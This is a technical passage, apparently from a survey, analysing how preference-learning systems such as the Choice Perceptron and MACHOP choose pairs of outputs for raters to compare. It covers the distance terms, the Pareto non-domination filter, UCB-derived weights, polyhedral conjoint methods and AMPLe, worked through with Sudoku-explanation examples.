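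The first task had only 256 possible products, few enough to include two Bayesian methods in the comparison. With queries of two products, the Choice Perceptron did better than SetMargin and one of the Bayesian methods but worse than the other. Both Bayesian methods needed far more computing time. With queries of four products, the Choice Perceptron and SetMargin needed a similar number of rounds, but the Choice Perceptron ran much faster.

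The second task was to configure a computer from thousands of valid combinations, which were too many for the Bayesian methods. When the raters' weights came from a uniform distribution, the Choice Perceptron consistently beat SetMargin and did as well with pairs as SetMargin did with sets of three. When the weights were normally distributed, SetMargin caught up after about 80 pairs.

Defresne and colleagues later ran both methods on this task for 100 rounds, with 80% of each simulated rater's weights set to zero and without tuning the learning rate. SetMargin finished with lower regret (4.9% against 6.6%), but the Choice Perceptron got below 10% regret after 51 queries, compared with 62 for SetMargin. So the Choice Perceptron's advantage on this task depends on the raters, the tuning and the number of labels available.

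Only the Choice Perceptron was tested on the third task, which was planning trips among ten cities, with 127 features. SetMargin would have needed about 300 yes-or-no variables, too many to solve while a rater waits. Sets of three trips led to much lower average regret than pairs. Sets of four did better still for about 40 rounds, then considerably worse. Dragone and colleagues suspected that the solver was running out of time, but raising its limit from 20 to 60 seconds did not help.

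These experiments compare complete systems. They include no version of the Choice Perceptron without the distance term, so they can't show how much that term contributed.

### Why the second output becomes a near-copy

The three Sudoku explanations show how the rule loses its diversity. Suppose the weights stay at (1,1), so that A is always the first output and only γ changes. B scores 9 and is at a distance of 6 from A, while C scores 8 and is at a distance of 1. As the second output, the rule picks whichever of B and C has the lower value in the table.

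| Round | γ | Value for B | Value for C | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −6.00 | −1.00 | B |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1.50 | 3.50 | B |
| 4 | 1/4 | 5.25 | 5.75 | B |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.50 | 6.50 | tie |
| 7 | 1/7 | 6.86 | 6.71 | C |
| 20 | 1/20 | 8.25 | 7.55 | C |

The rule selects B while γ is above 1/6 and C once γ falls below 1/6. From round 7 on, the rater compares A with C, a near-copy that uses one more fact and is no better in any respect. By the earlier calculation for a Bradley-Terry rater, the information gain per label drops from 0.295 bits to 0.014 bits.

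In practice the weights change after each label, so the switch can come sooner. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the rater picks A over B in the first two rounds, the weights become (1.8, 0.6). B then scores 15 and C scores 10.8. Distance can't make up this gap, and C becomes the second output in round 3. Answers that confirm the system's guess therefore speed up the decline. Any growth in the overall size of the weights also speeds it up, because the gaps between scores widen while the distances stay the same.

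The perceptron update makes matters worse because it changes the weights as much after an obvious answer as after any other. Suppose the weights are still (1,1) in round 7, and the rater picks A over C ten times. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become (2,1). Under these weights, a constraint bothers the rater only half as much as a fact, although none of the ten labels compared the two.

The outcome depends on which outputs the solver can find. Explanation D, with 6 facts and 2 constraints, has the same score as C but is three times as far from A. If D were available, the rule would never choose C, and would switch from B to D in round 5. Comparing A with D is a weaker query than comparing A with B, but it still involves a trade-off between facts and constraints. In the puzzle study, however, Foschini and colleagues found that the second output was often just the runner-up after a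 few rounds, and that it was often no better than the first on any objective. They added a constraint that excludes such outputs.

Defresne and colleagues measured how much harm similar pairs can do under a different selection rule. Their rule picks routes from a pool for estimated quality and uncertainty, and normally takes the two routes from different clusters of similar routes. Without the clusters, 98.3% of pairs were similar, and regret rose from 0.5% to 13.5%. The share of "no preference" answers rose only from 0.7% to 8.0%. Most similar pairs therefore still received a definite answer, so the main damage probably came from answers that gave the system little information. Some of the damage may instead have come from less variety between rounds, because the system normally draws the clusters at random.

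### What distance leaves open

Keeping γ high would not solve the problem, because a distant output can still be worse in every respect. In round 1, when only distance counts, an explanation with 9 facts and 6 constraints would rank above B as a partner for A because its distance from A is 8, even though almost any rater would reject it.

The rule can even reward making an output worse. Adding a superfluous fact worsens the score by the weight on facts but adds a distance bonus of 1/(t − 1), so the rule favours the addition whenever the weight is smaller than the bonus. After the first label in the earlier example, with a learning rate of 0.2, the weights were (0.2, 1.4) and B was the best output. In round 2, an extra fact would worsen the score by 0.2 and add a bonus of 1. If the solver could produce an explanation with 16 facts and 1 constraint, the rule would show it next to B instead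 of A. The rule therefore favours padding on objectives with small weights in early rounds, then near-copies in late rounds as the bonus shrinks.

Distance also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a delivery company compares its best route with two alternatives that have equal scores. The first takes 6 minutes longer and uses 2 litres less fuel, and the second takes 3 minutes less and uses 4 litres more. With time in minutes, the distances are 8 and 7, so the rule selects the first. With time in hours, they are 2.1 and 4.05, so it selects the second. Rescaling the weight on time can keep the scores the same, but the distance has no weights to rescale. An objective with large values, such as a price in euros alongside a count of components, can therefore account for almost all of the distance.

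Putting all objectives on the same scale removes this effect, but still treats them as equally important. Dragone and colleagues note in their survey of constructive methods that people often have strong preferences about a few features and hardly any about the rest. A car buyer may care about fuel consumption and boot space but not about top speed or wheel covers. The rule could show this buyer two cars that differ greatly in the features they don't care about but barely in the ones they do. MACHOP addresses this by giving each objective its own weight in the distance.

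## Pareto non-domination: refusing pairs whose answer is already implied

Besides changing how distance is measured, MACHOP rejects any candidate for the second output that is no better than the first on any objective, a relation called Pareto domination. Given whether higher or lower is better on each objective, the system can predict the rater's label on such a pair without the preference weights.

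### Why the label is implied

Foschini and colleagues define domination for objectives on which lower is better. An output y dominates y′ if y′ is strictly better on none of them, that is, if

φ_i(y) ≤ φ_i(y′) for every objective i

In the Sudoku example, A = (4,3) dominates C = (5,3), because C uses more facts and just as many constraints. Neither A nor B = (8,1) dominates the other, since A uses fewer facts and B uses fewer constraints. The usual textbook definition also requires the dominating output to be strictly better on at least one measure. Foschini and colleagues omit this requirement, so two outputs with identical values dominate each other.

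The proof that the label is implied takes one line. The gap between the two scores is

f(y′) − f(y) = w_1 (φ_1(y′) − φ_1(y)) + … + w_p (φ_p(y′) − φ_p(y))

If y dominates y′, every bracket is zero or positive. If no weight is negative, so is the sum, and y scores at least as well as y′. A rater who never errs therefore cannot prefer y′, and a label choosing y rules out no set of non-negative weights. A tie is possible only if the weight is zero on every objective where the outputs differ. For example, a rater who doesn't care about facts is indifferent between A and C.

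Conversely, if each output is strictly better on some objective, either label is possible, because a rater who puts nearly all the weight on one of those objectives will prefer the output that is better on it. So before the first label, an error-free rater's choice can narrow down the positive weights only if neither output dominates the other.

Once the rater has labeled some pairs, this condition no longer catches every pair whose answer is implied. Suppose the rater has picked B over A, which means that one constraint matters more to them than two facts. This also settles the comparison between A and D = (6,2), since D is better than A by one constraint and worse by two facts. The filter still keeps this pair because it ignores earlier labels. Methods that keep confidence intervals can exclude such pairs.

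### Giving the solver an "or"

MACHOP adds one condition to the search for the second output y²:

φ_1(y²) < φ_1(y¹) or φ_2(y²) < φ_2(y¹) or … or φ_p(y²) < φ_p(y¹)

Foschini and colleagues credit this condition to Sylva and Crema, whose 2004 method finds all the non-dominated solutions of an integer program. If A is the first output, the second must use at most 3 facts or at most 2 constraints, so B and D qualify but C doesn't.

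Solvers for linear problems normally require all constraints to hold at once. The textbook way to express an "or" is to add a yes-or-no variable z_i for each objective, equal to 1 or 0, and a large constant M:

φ_i(y²) ≤ φ_i(y¹) − 1 + M (1 − z_i) for every i, and z_1 + … + z_p ≥ 1

Because the objectives are whole-number counts, "strictly less" means "at least 1 less". For an objective such as price, someone has to choose the smallest improvement that counts. Setting z_1 to 1 enforces the limit of 3 facts. Setting it to 0 raises the limit to 3 + M, which has no effect if M is 80, since a Sudoku has only 81 cells. The final condition makes the solver enforce at least one limit.

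The condition is weak. An explanation with 3 facts and 20 constraints would pass when paired with A, although hardly anyone would choose it. The condition is also impossible to meet if the first output is the best available on every objective, because there is then no trade-off to ask about.

The formula only requires the second output to be better than the first on at least one objective. If the first output has the lowest score and all the weights are positive, then it is also better than the second on at least one objective. Otherwise the second output would be at least as good on every objective and strictly better on one, so it would have a lower score than the first.

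This guarantee no longer holds if a weight turns negative, as it can after a perceptron update. With the weights (−3,3) from the earlier example, C scores −6 and A scores −3. If these were the only two explanations, C would be the first output. A would pass the filter because it uses fewer facts, and the rater would see a dominated pair.

The second output in a pair can pass the filter even if a third output dominates it. The padded explanation from before, with 16 facts and 1 constraint, passes because it uses fewer constraints than A. In round 1, the Choice Perceptron's rule with the filter would pair it with A, because its distance from A is 14, compared with 6 for B. But B dominates the padded explanation, with half as many facts and no more constraints.

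Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the query. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, note that the Pareto-optimal options include a best one for every possible user, so the system never needs to recommend the padded explanation. Showing it to a rater can still be useful. If the weights add up to 1, a rater who picked B over A has a weight on facts below 1/3. Comparing A with the padded explanation sets 12 facts against 2 constraints, which tests whether that weight is above 1/7. This splits the remaining range almost in half, so an error-free label gives 0.985 bits of information.

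### How correct answers can make the system worse

A dominated pair wastes the rater's time and can also distort the weights, because the perceptron update changes them even when the answer was already implied. With a learning rate of 0.5, the ten labels for A over C in the earlier example would move the weights from (1,1) to (6,1), so that a fact counts as six times as bad as a constraint.

Suppose the rater's true weights are (1,3), so B is the best of the three. The system recommended A at the start and still does, but it would now take three labels for B over A to put B first, whereas one would have been enough at the starting weights.

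After ten truthful answers, the system can make a worse recommendation for the next Sudoku than it would have made without any labels. Suppose it must choose between an explanation with 6 facts and 2 constraints and another with 5 facts and 4 constraints. The rater's true scores for them are 12 and 17, where lower is better. The starting weights give 8 and 9, so the system would have correctly recommended the first. The new weights give 38 and 34, so it recommends the second, with a relative regret of 42%.

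Foschini and colleagues' filter prevents these updates as long as the weights stay positive, and it significantly lowered regret in seven of the eight setups they tested.

### Polyhedral query design in market research

Market researchers faced the same problem earlier in choice-based conjoint analysis, where customers choose between product descriptions and the researcher infers how much weight they give each feature. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, adapted the questions to each customer's previous answers. The weights that fit those answers form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Each question divides this region along the plane where the two products would tie, and the answer eliminates one side.

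Toubia and colleagues set four criteria for a good query:

- **Non-dominance:** neither product dominates the other, because a customer who chooses the dominating product eliminates nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the plane passes through the region that remains, so that either answer would shrink it. A against D fails this test once the rater has picked B over A.
- **Choice balance:** both answers are about equally likely, which shrinks the region fastest.
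- **Post-choice symmetry:** the plane cuts across the region's longest axis. A cut along that axis would refine what the researcher already knows well and leave the largest uncertainty untouched.

A plane that cuts the region in half automatically meets the first two criteria, so their algorithm aims for such a cut. It finds the centre of the region and its longest axis, then takes the two points where the axis meets the boundary. Each point is a possible set of weights, and the algorithm looks for a product that suits a customer with those weights. Both products are held below the same limit on value at the centre, so that they are roughly equal there. MACHOP works with a single estimate of the weights and has no region to halve, so it needs a separate test for domination.

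In simulations, the polyhedral method did well in many settings, particularly when customers differed widely and answered accurately. Accuracy matters because a single wrong answer permanently rules out the true weights. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* acknowledges that response errors can propagate this way and proposes a version of the method that allows for them.

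The original method also has no proof that the region shrinks to a single point. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, give two reasons. The available products may not produce the intended cut, so successive cuts can be nearly parallel, and the method doesn't control how far the remaining weights can lie from its chosen centre.

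Their alternative starts with the cuts and then constructs products to match. Since the N weights add up to 1, only N − 1 of them are free. In each round, the method finds the smallest ball that encloses the region and asks N − 1 queries, whose planes all pass through the ball's centre at right angles to one another. If the rater never errs, each round multiplies the limit on the ball's radius by

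√(1 − 1/(N − 1))

With three weights, two queries reduce this limit by 29%. With twelve weights, the number used in the Sudoku study, halving the limit takes 15 rounds, or 165 queries. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in numerical tests the new method converged about as well as the old one. The guarantee also requires being able to construct products with exactly the right differences, which is possible with some products but not with explanations of a given Sudoku step.

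### Chatbot responses with named objectives

A domination filter compares responses objective by objective, so it needs several scores for each response, and an ordinary reward model gives only one. Research on personalised chatbots provides several scores. *Comparison-based Active Preference Learning for Multi-dimensional Personalization* (Oh, Lee and Ok, 2024) introduces AMPLe, a method for learning how much each user values attributes such as helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Existing reward models score the responses on these attributes. In another task, GPT-4 rates summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. AMPLe represents each user's preferences as non-negative attribute weights that add up to 1.

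AMPLe has no domination filter and removes only pairs with identical scores from its pool, but its selection rule ranks dominated pairs last. Like the cautious form of volume removal, the rule chooses the query whose less likely answer has the highest probability, but it uses a different model of the rater. AMPLe multiplies the probability of weights that agree with a label by 1 − γ and the probability of weights that disagree by γ, where γ is below one half. The size of the score gap does not affect these factors. All possible weights predict the same answer on a dominated pair, so its less likely answer has probability γ, the lowest possible value.

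In the Sudoku example, if the weight on facts is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the less likely answer a probability of 0.38 for A and C and 0.35 for A and B, so the rule would choose the dominated pair, A and C. With AMPLe's model and a γ of 0.1, these probabilities are 0.10 and 0.37, so the rule chooses A and B.

Oh and colleagues also prove that dominated pairs can mislead maximum likelihood. In their example, higher scores are better, the user never errs and the true weights are (0.1, 0.9). Only one pair in the pool involves a trade-off, with one response 4 points better on the first attribute and the other 1 point better on the second. In every other pair, one response is 1 point better on the first attribute and equal on the second, so the user always picks it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these consistent choices are more likely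 when the first weight is large. They therefore push the estimate of the first weight up and, because the weights add up to 1, the estimate of the second down.

If the system samples these pairs at random for long enough, six dominated pairs for every informative one are enough to make it predict the wrong answer on the informative pair. With nineteen dominated pairs for every informative one, the estimate reaches (1,0). This happens because the learner's model assumes the user makes mistakes, when in fact the user makes none. With a correct model of the user's errors, maximum likelihood would avoid this problem in the long run. In AMPLe's update, answers to dominated pairs have no effect because they multiply the probability of all weights by the same factor. The answer to the informative pair favours first weights below 0.2.

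After ten labels from simulated users who made no errors, AMPLe's estimates gave the wrong prediction for 2.7% of pairs on the chatbot task and 1.2% on a summary task. Choosing pairs at random, with the same update, gave error rates of 4.3% and 9.0%. With noisy simulated users, the rates were 4.0% and 8.7% for AMPLe and 11.0% and 21.8% for random pairs. These comparisons test the selection rule as a whole, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding dominated pairs.

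Domination is less certain for text than for puzzles because a helpfulness score is another model's estimate, while the number of facts in an explanation is known exactly. A difference of a hundredth of a point can decide whether one response dominates another, even if the user can't see the difference or would rank the two responses the other way round.

### When a dominated pair is worth showing

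Foschini and colleagues assume that the better direction of every objective is known. This is reasonable for the number of facts in an explanation, but not for humour or the length of a reply. Suppose fewer facts are assumed to be better, but a rater prefers more facts and fewer constraints. In every non-dominated pair of Sudoku explanations, one has more facts and fewer constraints, and the rater picks that one. These answers also fit a rater who doesn't care about facts. Only a dominated pair such as A and C could reveal the mistake, and the filter excludes such pairs.

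In one application, Toubia and colleagues used warm-up questions to learn which version of each feature the customer liked least. If two outputs differ on a single objective, one error-free answer shows whether the rater prefers more or less of it. Wei and colleagues' method allows weights of either sign, but finding all the signs can take many general queries. With five weights, the smallest of size 0.1, and a starting region that fits in a ball of radius 1, up to 124 queries are needed under their guarantee.

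Raters' mistakes are another reason to show a dominated pair. Suppose A is paired with an explanation that has 12 facts and 3 constraints. A Bradley-Terry rater almost always picks A unless facts hardly matter to them, so choosing the longer explanation is evidence that they give facts very little weight. Under the earlier table's assumptions, a label for this pair provides 0.129 bits, more than the 0.111 bits for A and D, but the filter excludes this pair and allows A and D.

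This advantage depends on how people make mistakes. Foschini and colleagues' simulated raters mislabel 10% of pairs however large the gap between the outputs, because they believe real users' mistakes don't depend on the gap either. If they are right, the choice between A and a longer explanation with the same constraints gives no information about the weights.

*Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2017) examines surveys of the kind used in transport research. Their working paper, *Detecting dominancy and accounting for scale differences when using stated choice data*, reports that a dominant alternative affects scale, which in these models reflects how consistently people choose the higher-scoring option, and that this can bias the estimated weights. A learner that assumes the same level of noise for all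 pairs may therefore draw the wrong conclusions from the dominated ones.

A "no preference" answer to a dominated pair can also be informative. Shao and colleagues assume that users give this answer whenever the gap in value is no larger than a fixed threshold, so if a rater can't choose between A and C, one additional fact matters very little to them.

Survey designers can also include dominated pairs as attention checks. Someone who clicks at random will fail at least one of five checks 97% of the time. *Identifying Inconsistent Responses in Stated Choice Surveys Using a Dominance-Based Approach* develops a related test for respondents whose behaviour changes during a survey, for example from fatigue. A system should not pass the answers to these checks to a perceptron update. It should also be sure which direction is preferred on each attribute, or it may mistake an unusual preference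 for carelessness.

### How often pairs are dominated

If p objectives vary independently and never tie, each is equally likely to favour either output. One output dominates the other if all p objectives favour the same one, which happens with a probability of

2 × (1/2)^p = 2^(1−p)

If objectives are independent, the chance that one output in a random pair dominates the other is 50% for two objectives, 25% for three and 0.2% for ten. For the twelve Sudoku objectives it would be 0.05%, so a filter would hardly ever reject a random pair. But Foschini and colleagues found that the first output often dominated the second.

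Ties explain part of the difference. If two outputs differ on only k objectives, the same calculation gives a 2^(1−k) chance that one dominates the other, which is 100% for one objective and 50% for two. The Sudoku objectives often tie, and at least four of the twelve counts are zero for both A and B. The Choice Perceptron also tends to pair near-copies in later rounds, and these may differ on only one or two objectives.

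The objectives aren't independent either. One Sudoku objective counts the facts in the same row, column or block that have a different value from the explained digit. Three others count the facts from the row, the column and the block separately, so an additional fact can worsen several objectives at once. Domination can therefore be common among outputs chosen for a low score, even with twelve objectives.

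If neither of two outputs dominates the other, each is better than the other on at least one objective. The filter accepts any such pair, even if the rater hardly cares about the objectives on which the outputs differ.

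## Upper confidence bounds on objectives: deciding in which respects two outputs should differ

The non-domination filter ensures that a pair involves a trade-off, but it doesn't determine which objectives the two outputs should trade off. MACHOP does this with the distance term it takes from the Choice Perceptron. It multiplies the difference in each objective by a weight that is larger if the objective seems important to the rater or if few earlier pairs have differed on it. Foschini and colleagues adapted the formula for these weights from a rule for playing slot machines.

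### The bandit problem and UCB1

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses among several slot machines, called arms, whose average payouts are unknown. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record can get stuck on a worse one, because the best machine may pay nothing on its first play and never be played again. Choosing a machine at random for a fixed share of plays avoids this, but the gambler keeps losing money on worse machines even after it is clear which is best. Regret, the expected payout lost by not always playing the best machine, therefore grows in proportion to the number of plays.

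Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a rule called UCB1 that does much better. It plays every machine once and from then on always plays the machine with the highest value of

average reward of machine i + √(2 ln n / n_i)

where n is the number of plays so far and n_i is the number on machine i. The second term is the bonus. It shrinks when the gambler plays the machine and grows slowly while the gambler plays others, because ln n keeps rising.

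The size of the bonus comes from Hoeffding's inequality, as notes from the University of Bristol explain. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the probability that a machine's true mean exceeds its average over n_i plays by more than x is at most e^(−2 n_i x²). Setting x equal to UCB1's bonus makes this limit 1/n⁴, which is one in 160,000 after 20 total plays. A machine's true mean is therefore very unlikely to exceed its average plus the bonus.

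This optimism limits the plays wasted on worse machines. Let Δ be the gap between the mean of a worse machine and that of the best one. UCB1 can prefer the worse machine only if at least one of three things is true:

- the best machine's average is so far below its true mean that even the bonus doesn't make up the difference;
- the worse machine's average is above its true mean by more than its bonus;
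- the worse machine's bonus is more than half of Δ.

Hoeffding's inequality makes errors in the averages as large as these very rare. The bonus falls to half of Δ once the gambler has played the worse machine about 8 ln n / Δ² times. Auer and colleagues therefore prove that the expected number of plays on a worse machine is at most

8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

Suppose one machine pays out 90% of the time and another 60%. In 10,000 plays, UCB1 plays the worse one at most about 823 times on average, for a regret of at most 247. Choosing at random would play it 5,000 times on average, for a regret of 1,500. UCB1's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, and Lai and Robbins had already proved that, under mild conditions, no rule can achieve a slower rate in the long run.

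The proof requires rewards between 0 and 1. It also requires each machine's expected reward, given that machine's past rewards, to stay constant. The machines don't have to be independent of each other.

### Objectives as arms

MACHOP treats each objective as an arm. A pair whose outputs differ on an objective counts as one play of that arm. The reward is 1 if the output that the rater picks is the better one on that objective, and 0 if it is the worse one. For each objective i, the system keeps two numbers:

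N_i = the number of past queries whose outputs differed on objective i

q_i = the share of those queries in which the chosen output was better on objective i

If |Q| is the number of queries so far, the weight of the objective is

u_i = q_i + 2 √(ln |Q| / N_i)

and the distance between a candidate y and the first output y¹ becomes

d_u(y, y¹) = u_1 |φ_1(y) − φ_1(y¹)| + … + u_p |φ_p(y) − φ_p(y¹)|

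These weights affect only the distance. The score f still uses the preference weights that the system learns from the labels.

As an example, take two Sudoku objectives after 20 queries. "Row facts" is the number of digits the explanation uses from the cell's own row, and "other blocks" is the number of rules about blocks that don't contain the cell.

| Objective | Pairs that differed (N_i) | Chosen output was better | q_i | Bonus | Weight u_i |
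|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row facts | 18 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Other blocks | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.98 |

The rater has favoured fewer row facts more often than fewer other blocks, but four pairs are weak evidence, so the second objective gets the larger weight.

Now suppose the learned preference weights are both 1 and the solver must choose between two candidates for the second output. Compared with the first output, candidate E uses three more row facts and one fewer other block, while candidate F uses one fewer row fact and three more other blocks. Both candidates score 2 points worse than the first output and are at an unweighted distance of 4 from it. The weighted distances are 6.43 for E and 7.43 for F, so MACHOP shows F and learns more about the objective it has rarely tested.

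UCB1 plays only the machine with the highest value, whereas MACHOP uses all the weights at once. In the example, a one-unit difference in other blocks counts about a third more than a one-unit difference in row facts. The rater will still see explanations that differ in row facts if those are the only ones with good scores.

An objective on which no pair has differed gets an infinite weight, which corresponds to UCB1's initial play of every machine. Taken literally, the formula then gives priority to any candidate that differs on this objective, however bad its score. The weight becomes finite once one pair has differed on the objective. All the weights are infinite in the first round, so a program has to replace them with a large number.

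### How large the bonus should be

MACHOP's bonus is about 1.4 times as large as UCB1's. ENS Lyon's *Multi-armed bandits and beyond* uses the same larger bonus, so the choice is not unusual, but it matters over the short training runs in the puzzle study. After 50 queries, the most that any participant answered for one method, the bonus is 0.56 even for an objective on which every pair differed. Before the bonus is added, an objective that always agreed with the rater's choice scores only 1 higher than one that never did. An objective that differed in all 50 pairs and was better in every chosen output therefore has a weight of 1.56, which is lower than the 1.64 for an objective that differed in 12 pairs and was better in half of those choices.

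For most of the training, the weights depend more on how often an objective has varied than on how important it seems. A smaller bonus would change that. Auer and colleagues also tested UCB1-TUNED, a variant whose bonus is at most a quarter of MACHOP's. It did substantially better than UCB1 in nearly all of their simulations, although they couldn't prove a regret bound for it. With this bonus, the weights in the example would be 0.87 for row facts and 0.68 for other blocks, and the system would show E instead of F. Foschini and colleagues tuned the learning rate but report no tests of other values for the constant 2.

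The weights also don't solve the problem of units. Both q_i and N_i record whether and in which direction two outputs differed, but not by how much. After 20 queries, every finite weight lies between 0.77 and 4.46, a range too narrow to prevent an objective with very large values from dominating the distance.

### Why not use the learned weights?

The simplest way to weight the distance is to set u_i equal to the learned weight w_i, the system's existing estimate of how much objective i matters. Foschini and colleagues also tested this. This weighting corrects a flaw in the unweighted distance, which can reward the solver for making the second output worse.

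To see why, suppose all the learned weights are positive. In round t, the rule multiplies the estimated value of every improvement over the first output by t/(t − 1) and that of every deterioration by (t − 2)/(t − 1). In round 10, these factors are 10/9 and 8/9. The second output can therefore be a little worse in some respects if it is better in others, but from round 3 on, an extra fact that brings no improvement always counts against it.

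UCB weights don't have this property. The solver still rewards padding on objective i whenever w_i is smaller than the distance bonus, which is now u_i/(t − 1). After 20 queries, the other-blocks objective has a bonus of 1.98/20, or about 0.1. If its learned weight were 0.05, the solver would favour explanations with unnecessary rules about other blocks. The non-domination filter doesn't rule out such padding.

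With learned weights, early mistakes can last. Foschini and colleagues warn that the system may concentrate too much on the objectives that seemed important at the start. The perceptron update makes this worse because it leaves a weight unchanged if the two outputs are equal on that objective. Suppose the weight on other blocks drops from 1 to 0.1 after a few unlucky labels. A difference in other blocks then adds only a tenth as much to the distance, so fewer of the chosen pairs differ on it, and the system gets fewer labels that could correct the mistake. If the weight turns negative, the distance term penalises pairs that differ on the objective.

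UCB weights counteract this because they depend on the number of tests. If pairs stop differing on other blocks, N_i stays at 4 while |Q| grows, and the bonus rises from 1.73 after 20 queries to 2.15 after 100. In the puzzle experiments, UCB weights gave lower regret than the unweighted distance for both kinds of puzzle, while learned weights helped only with Sudoku.

### Where the analogy breaks down

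The rewards in MACHOP are always 0 or 1, so they meet the requirement in UCB1's proof that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The other parts of the proof don't apply to MACHOP. Foschini and colleagues say only that UCB inspired their rule, and they don't claim a guarantee.

One difference is that a query plays several arms at once. The two explanations from the puzzle study, A and B, differ on at least five of the twelve Sudoku objectives. B has fewer distant facts, fewer rules about the cell's own row and fewer rules about other blocks, but more facts from the cell's surroundings and one more rule about the cell's own block. If a rater picks B, MACHOP credits the three objectives on which B is better and counts the label against the two on which it is worse, although the rater may have cared about only one of the five.

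Auer and colleagues allow the rewards of different machines to depend on each other, so shared labels alone would not invalidate their theorem. But the count in their proof is of how often a machine can have the highest value, and this limits the number of plays only if the gambler always plays the machine with the highest value. In MACHOP, an objective with a low weight can differ in every pair simply because the available explanations differ on it.

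A more serious problem is that q_i depends on which pairs the system shows. Suppose a rater never errs and gives a fact a weight of 1, a constraint a weight of 3, and a third objective a weight of 0. In each row of the table, the third objective varies independently of the other two.

| Pairs shown | q for facts | q for constraints | q for the ignored objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences vary independently* | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
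| Two facts against one constraint | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Four facts against one constraint | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

*Assuming normally distributed differences with the same spread on every objective.

An objective that the rater ignores gets a q of 0.5, not 0, because the chosen output is better on it half of the time by chance. Facts matter to this rater, but if every pair trades two facts against one constraint, their q is 0, which ranks them below the objective the rater ignores. If every pair trades four facts against one constraint, the same rater's choices give facts a q of 1.

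UCB1 requires each arm's expected reward to stay constant. In MACHOP, the pairs depend on the learned weights, which change after nearly every label, so the rates at which the pairs trade one objective against another also change. The average q_i therefore combines labels from pairs with different trade-offs and may not converge to a value that reflects the rater's preferences.

The overlap between the Sudoku objectives causes a different distortion. If two objectives tend to rise together and a rater dislikes only one, the other will also tend to receive credit for the rater's choices.

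Even if all the conditions held, the guarantee would be of little use at this scale. With a gap of 0.3 between two arms, the bound allows about 414 plays of the worse arm in 100 rounds, so it restricts nothing. UCB1's guarantee also concerns regret, which does not measure whether the learned weights lead to good recommendations. Keeping regret low means playing the best arm as often as possible. That suits a gambler, but a preference learner has no reason to want every pair to differ on the objective with the highest q.

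The Choice Perceptron's regret theorem covers any rule for choosing queries, but it assumes the ordinary perceptron update, so it doesn't cover the final version of MACHOP. Before each update, that version rescales every objective by the larger of the two outputs' values, to stop objectives with large numbers from dominating.

Suppose a rater with true weights (1, 3) correctly prefers an explanation with 8 facts and 2 constraints, which scores 14, to one with 4 facts and 3 constraints, which scores 13. The ordinary update moves the weights in the direction (4, −1), which gives a gain of 4 − 3 = 1 under the true weights. After rescaling, the direction is (0.5, −0.33), and the gain is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. Dragone and colleagues' proof requires the average gain never to be negative, so it does not apply to the rescaled update.

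### Counting objectives one at a time

MACHOP's counts also don't show whether the system has tested the right combinations of objectives. Suppose each of the first 20 pairs trades two facts against one constraint. Both objectives then have an N_i of 20 and get the smallest possible bonus. But if the rater makes no errors, the 20 labels only show whether one constraint matters more than two facts, not how much more.

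Other methods measure uncertainty about the weights jointly. Stanford's lecture slides on bandits with linear scores use the sum of the Fisher information matrices described earlier, plus a term for the system's initial assumptions. In the example, the labels would add plenty of information about the trade-off of two facts against one constraint but none about the direction (1,2), as with repeated queries on A and B.

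*Pure Exploration with Structured Preference Feedback* (2021) likewise reduces uncertainty along the differences between pairs of options. According to the paper, a system looking for the best option should ideally concentrate on the differences between that option and the rest. The paper's adaptive variant focuses its queries this way, but it discards the data from earlier batches to keep its confidence intervals valid. MACHOP also compares along such differences, because it always shows its current favourite as the first output, but its bonus doesn't measure how uncertain those differences are.

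Most upper-confidence-bound rules for preferences treat the outputs as the arms. Defresne and colleagues did this with routes from a pool, and *Selective Ensemble Based on Preference-Directed Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) gives each option a separate bound for every direction of preference and ranks the options by their lowest bound. MACHOP can keep records for twelve objectives, which stay the same from one puzzle to the next, but not for each explanation, because the solver builds new explanations for every query.

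### The effect of the 1/t factor

Dragone and colleagues set γ, the share given to distance in the Choice Perceptron's rule, to 1/t so that the system would explore at first and rely on its estimates once they had improved. Foschini and colleagues describe two changes to the choice of the second output, the non-domination condition and the weights in the distance. Neither affects γ, and the appendix lists no other setting for it. The AAAI version has the same formulas. So in MACHOP as published, the weighted distance still counts 1/(t − 1) times as much as the score.

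UCB1 eventually plays every arm again because the bonus for a neglected arm grows without limit while the average rewards stay between 0 and 1. In MACHOP, the division by t − 1 largely cancels this effect because the logarithm grows far more slowly than t − 1. Suppose no pair after the first 20 queries differs on other blocks. The weight of that objective grows from 1.98 to 2.40 by query 100, but the effect of one unit of difference on the choice of the second output falls from 1.98/20 = 0.099 points of score to 2.40/100 = 0.024. An objective on which only one pair has differed may therefore never be tested again.

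In the earlier example, F's lead over E was also small. After 20 queries, the difference of 1.00 between their weighted distances is equivalent to 0.05 points of score. If E's score had been 0.1 better than F's, the system would have chosen E despite the weights. Late in training, the second output is therefore roughly the best-scoring explanation that passes the filter, and the weights decide only between candidates with nearly equal scores. The weights must have most of their influence in the early rounds, when distance still has a large effect on the choice and the weights are based on only a few labels.

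With a constant γ, only the bonus would control how quickly exploration declines, as in UCB1. A constant γ would also keep rewarding superfluous facts and constraints on objectives with small learned weights. Foschini and colleagues report no experiment with a different schedule.

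## What the puzzle experiments found

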